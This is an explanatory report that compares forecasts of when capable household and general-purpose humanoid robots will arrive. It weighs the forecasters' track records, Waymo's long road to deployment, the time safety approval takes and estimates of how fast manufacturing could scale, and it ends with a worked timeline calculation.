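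| Holson | Early 2026 | Home robots | At least 6 years away | Demonstrations came early, but reliability takes long |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Robots build a small house alone | August 2032 | None listed |
| Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | A robot on sale changes nappies safely | July 2041 | None listed |
| Brooks | 2025 | Robots in use approach the dexterity of human hands | Not by 2036 | Companies collect the wrong data |
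| Cotra | 2026 | AI sustains itself without people | Over 50% within 10 years | Robots mainly lack good brains, and AI is improving fast |
| Lee | 2026 | The same | Under 10% within 20 years | Hands, repair costs and slow scaling |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Change in the number of US labourers and movers since 2025 | −1.8% by 2030, −6.5% by 2035 | Capable robots may come soon, but replacing workers takes millions of them |

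### Different events, different dates

Many of these forecasts are compatible because they concern different milestones: a robot doing a task once for a video, doing it reliably as a product, earning more than it costs in a job, or replacing most manual workers. Years can separate each milestone from the next.

Musk's date is for production, and a company can mass-produce robots that do very little. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that most humanoids sold today are bought for research or marketing. Brooks's date is for dexterity compared with a human hand. He and Holson could both be right, because a home robot could tidy and clean reliably with a two-fingered gripper whose dexterity Brooks would still call pathetic. Brooks also allows that dexterity may "improve markedly" by 2036.

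Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts as much as the choice of event. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, which is nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

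In late 2025, forecasts on two sites also differed on when a reliable, general household robot would be developed. The median forecast among 53 people on Metaculus was August 2032, with only a little over a 25% chance of a date before 2030. On a betting market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, the chance was 49%. Under its rules, someone anywhere in the world must have developed a robot that does chores "to a high level of reliability". Forecasts could easily differ by a few years depending on how reliable the robot has to be, and for how many chores.

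The forecast for the question about a $20,000 robot changed most, rising from about 45% in autumn 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Some of the rise probably reflects real progress in learning, but the forecasters also listed the low price of existing robots and uncertainty about the rules as reasons to expect a yes. A cheap robot that learns a few simple tasks from video might meet the question's criteria and still fail at most housework.

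Employment forecasts are an even less direct guide to future robot skill. Metaculus checks them against the US government's annual count of workers in each occupation, which also depends on wages, demand and the wider economy.

| US occupation | Median change by 2030 | Median change by 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
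| Janitors and cleaners | −2.1% | −2.8% | −16.8% to +6.8% |
| Construction workers | +2.5% | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |

Forecasters expect AI to reduce the number of software developers more than the number of labourers and movers. They don't expect robots to replace most manual workers by 2035, although they see about a one-in-four chance that more than a fifth of labouring and moving jobs will be gone by then. One forecaster expects few losses by 2030 because many jobs will still need a person for some part of the work. If a robot can do 95% of a warehouse job, the warehouse may still need to employ someone for the other 5%.

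The professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* disagree much as everyone else does. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental, citing their energy use, speed, cost and dexterity. Yann Rivière, who also wrote Epoch AI's reports on robots, points out that eliminating 7 million jobs takes "a lot of robots".

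### What the forecasters really disagree about

Cotra and Lee disagree about the same event, so differences in wording can't explain their disagreement. Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are of little use because of "bad brains" rather than "bad bodies". Lee thinks today's robots are far less durable than people and have far worse hands. He imagines a robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days.

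The evidence from 2026 supports Cotra on many household tasks. Figure's robot improved from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes with no change to its body. The evidence supports Lee on wear and on tasks where the hand hides the point of contact. Lee suggests redesigning machines with bigger knobs to make up for robots' bad hands. That would help a factory owner, but not a robot that has to work in ordinary homes.

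Brooks's main objection is still that companies collect the wrong data, and he is confident that this objection will hold for the next ten years. He is less sure that learning is the wrong approach altogether, and admits that this argument "may not hold up". The peanut butter and key tasks make his confidence about the data look too high. He still has a good case on tasks such as lifting an elderly person out of bed, where the robot has to control large forces against a soft, moving body.

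Forecasters also differ on how far skills will transfer. Holson expects each step towards generality to take about ten times as much data, while Cotra expects robotics to progress as language models did. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, she says, but models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing together by training on a very broad range of text. If robots learn physical skills the same way, the number of tasks they can do could jump within a year or two. The robot that handled an air fryer without demonstrations is a small sign of this, though nobody has seen a jump of that size in robotics.

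Cotra's ten-year estimate also assumes that AI will speed up engineering. She expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent. Part of her probability doesn't depend on humanoid robots, because she can imagine a very intelligent AI directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Someone who finds that implausible should expect self-sufficient AI later than she does, but could still agree with her about robots.

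Lee replies that intelligence doesn't remove practical obstacles. If all semiconductor workers vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks, he thinks everyone else might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then, since automating the work is profitable, or that AI will be able to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve. Her answer is plausible for running a factory that already has robots in it, but weaker for developing a durable fingertip, because someone still has to build each version and test it until it wears out.

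Lee and Cotra would both revise their forecasts based on progress in robotics. Lee would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, even with poor hands. Cotra would push her date later if general-purpose robotics were "totally stagnant" for a couple of years, which it clearly wasn't in 2026. Lee's test is harder to apply because robot makers publish little about repairs.

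### Who has been right so far

Brooks has the longest public forecasting record. In January 2018 he published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He updated them in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | His assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hoped | Open; progress "very slow" |
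| Robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026; affordable product not before 2035 | No demonstration yet |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, scored early |
| Robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025; in use not before 2028 | No demonstration; second date scored early as correct |

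These results are less impressive than they look. A prediction that something will happen "not before 2028" is wrong only if it happens earlier, so it counts as correct even if the thing never happens. Anyone who said in 2018 that every robot milestone was at least ten years away would also have scored well. Brooks himself says he was too optimistic overall, because several things he thought could happen by now have not. A better test was his prediction that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers had already published the key ideas. He counts large language models, which took off in 2023, as confirming it.

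Brooks has been worse at predicting what laboratories are about to achieve. In September 2025 he claimed that current methods would not learn dexterous tasks, which looked doubtful by December. In January 2026 he said that humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but Agility's Digit was moving totes for a paying customer. In mid-2026 he complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes soon answered part of that complaint, though the task was putting away toys, which doesn't require climbing stairs. Brooks therefore seems better at predicting when people will be able to buy a technology than when it will first work.

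Holson underestimated how quickly robots would progress, whereas most enthusiasts overestimate it. He had chosen his chores expecting robots to do some bronze ones in a month or two, silver and gold ones in the following six months, and the hardest in a year to a year and a half. They did almost all of them in three months. He cut nine years from his forecast because he had expected even a demonstration of useful work in a home to take much longer. Both his figures are minimums, so neither is an estimate of when he expects a home robot.

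Companies' forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In October 2025, as Musk's first deadline was about to pass, Metaculus (2024) forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of being able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. They didn't expect consumers to be able to buy one until May 2029. Agility's factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it makes 150 to 500. Investors told Brooks in 2025 that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years.

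Researchers without a product to sell have been too optimistic as well. In a 2016 survey, also led by Grace, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years. In early 2026 the best robots still took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel.

### From the first success to a product

Holson's main reason for caution is Waymo, the self-driving taxi company that began as a Google project. It was driving on public roads in 2009, and he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. (Waymo had opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, so the wait was 11 or 15 years depending on the city.)

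The wait is much longer when measured from the first demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. He first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but it took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents.

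The last few percentage points of reliability took most of that time. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long 99.99% would take. The cars still need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote workers. So many requests came at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Home robots could also rely on remote workers, and a storm or power cut could likewise cause thousands of robots to need help at once.

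Waymo's progress is an imperfect guide to how soon robots will arrive. A company can sell a home robot at a lower level of reliability, because a robot that fails to fold a shirt can try again, while a driving mistake at 100 kilometres an hour can kill several people. This should make home robots quicker to reach the market than robotaxis. Much of Waymo's early work also came before today's neural networks. But a home robot has hundreds of jobs in rooms with no common rules, while a taxi only has to drive, on roads with painted lines and common rules. This should make home robots slower to become general.

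Simple robots can be slow to spread too. Six years ago, Lee watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked, and Starship has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profits held them back.

Safety approval adds another delay, mostly for robots that walk. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot may fall on someone when it loses power. Brooks's former company solved a smaller version of this problem for robot arms with a circuit that made an unpowered motor act as a strong brake, so the arms sank slowly. Nobody has an equivalent for a whole walking body. Lighter robots are safer, but they are too weak to hold up an elderly person. The commenter who apparently works for Agility described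 a 24-month plan for a robot that can safely work beside people in industry, which would put it in 2027. He called this timeline conservative, but Brooks was skeptical.

Proving that a robot is safe also takes longer than proving that it is competent. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that serious injuries happen less than once in a million hours, the robots would have to work for about 3 million hours without one. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take

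$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 20} = 150 \text{ days}$$

That is manageable for a large company, but a single injury would extend the test, and a major software update might restart it. Holson thinks the industry's plan is to make robots so valuable that society creates a new safety category for them, as it did for cars. Like Brooks, he favours wheels, which he thinks would make robots safe much sooner.

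### How fast factories could follow

Epoch AI estimated how quickly production could grow if a robot suddenly became able to do most manual work. According to Denain and Rivière, makers produced roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, makers would produce about 64,000 in 2026 and around 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from very low output and most buyers so far don't need the robots to be useful.

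The final count for 2026 isn't in yet, and any total will need careful reading because a company may produce or ship robots without deploying them. Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* reports that Brooks distinguishes these three stages and counts a robot as deployed only once customers depend on it enough to call at 3 a.m. when it stops. Brooks's own company had only just deployed its 100th warehouse robot at the time.

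To make their estimate, Denain and Rivière first looked at past surges in demand, such as the one for American fighter planes in the Second World War, when yearly growth in output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Comparable surges multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They then assumed that demand for robots would surge at the end of 2027, when makers would be producing about 200,000 humanoids a year. A similar increase in growth would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

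Their second method asks what would run out. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Cameras and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid in their estimate uses six, so

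$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

is the present ceiling, even if every one of these gears goes into a humanoid. Suppliers could expand, because reducers don't need the clean rooms that computer chips do. With that included, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable to Denain and Rivière, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million unlikely without unusual luck. Hands with many joints would make the shortage worse, since they could triple the number of reducers in each robot.

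The second method is the better guide for the first few years, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made. It may still be too cautious, because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots and AI that runs the expansion. Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Metaculus forecasters give an 80% chance that some company or state will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031.

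The estimates rule out some claims. Brooks cites a humanoid company's chief executive who said humanoids would be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Even if annual output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030, the top of the plausible range, the whole world would make only about 7.5 million in those three years.

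The slower robots are, the more of them it takes to replace workers. A robot that works 140 hours a week at a fifth of human speed does 28 hours of human work, or 0.7 of a full-time job. Replacing the 7 million US labourers and movers would take 10 million such robots, but only 2 million robots working the same hours at human speed. An economy with slower robots therefore needs more factories.

### One timeline worked through

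A simple calculation can combine these delays. It starts in September 2026 with Figure's robot, which failed in 44% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Suppose that "about as reliably as a person" means failing 1% of the time, that failures halve every year, and that robots extend this reliability from three chores to most manual tasks along the way. If $f_0$ is the failure rate now, $f_1$ the target and $T$ the time it takes to halve failures, the wait is

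$$t = T \log_2 \frac{f_0}{f_1} = 1 \times \log_2 \frac{44}{1} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

A human-level robot would then exist in early 2032. If safety approval and field trials take two more years, and makers need another three years to reach an output of several million robots a year, they would reach that output in early 2037. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Human-level robot exists | Several million made a year |
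|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2032 | Early 2037 |
| Failures halve every 6 months | Mid-2029 | Mid-2034 |
| Failures halve every 2 years | Mid-2037 | Mid-2042 |
| Robots start from an 88% failure rate | Early 2033 | Early 2038 |
| Robots must fail only 0.1% of the time | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 |
| Approval and trials take 5 years | Early 2032 | Early 2040 |
| Expanding production takes 5 years | Early 2032 | Early 2039 |

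The forecast date depends most on the pace of improvement, with eight years between the fast and slow cases. The current failure rate has little effect, because even if robots now fail 88% of the time, as Stanford's AI Index found for household tasks, the rate would have to halve only one more time.

The pace is also the least certain assumption. On three tasks, Generalist cut its average failure rate from 36% to 1% in about five months, or roughly one halving a month, but it trained the robots on those same tasks. Waymo's slow progress beyond 99% suggests a slower pace. One halving a year is a guess between the two, and it may be too slow if Cotra is right about AI-assisted engineering. If each halving took 20% less time than the one before, the first date would move to early 2030. Building factories while waiting for approval could also bring the second date forward by up to two years,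 but companies would risk making robots that regulators reject.

The calculation assumes that failures keep falling, which Brooks's objection in effect denies. If robots without good touch stayed at a 10% failure rate, more years of the same training would not help, and the date would depend on when someone gave robots a sense of touch cheap and durable enough for daily work. Robots might still do most tasks reliably if the failures were concentrated in a few, such as finding a key in a pocket, but a plumber would be much harder to replace because plumbers often work by feel behind a sink.
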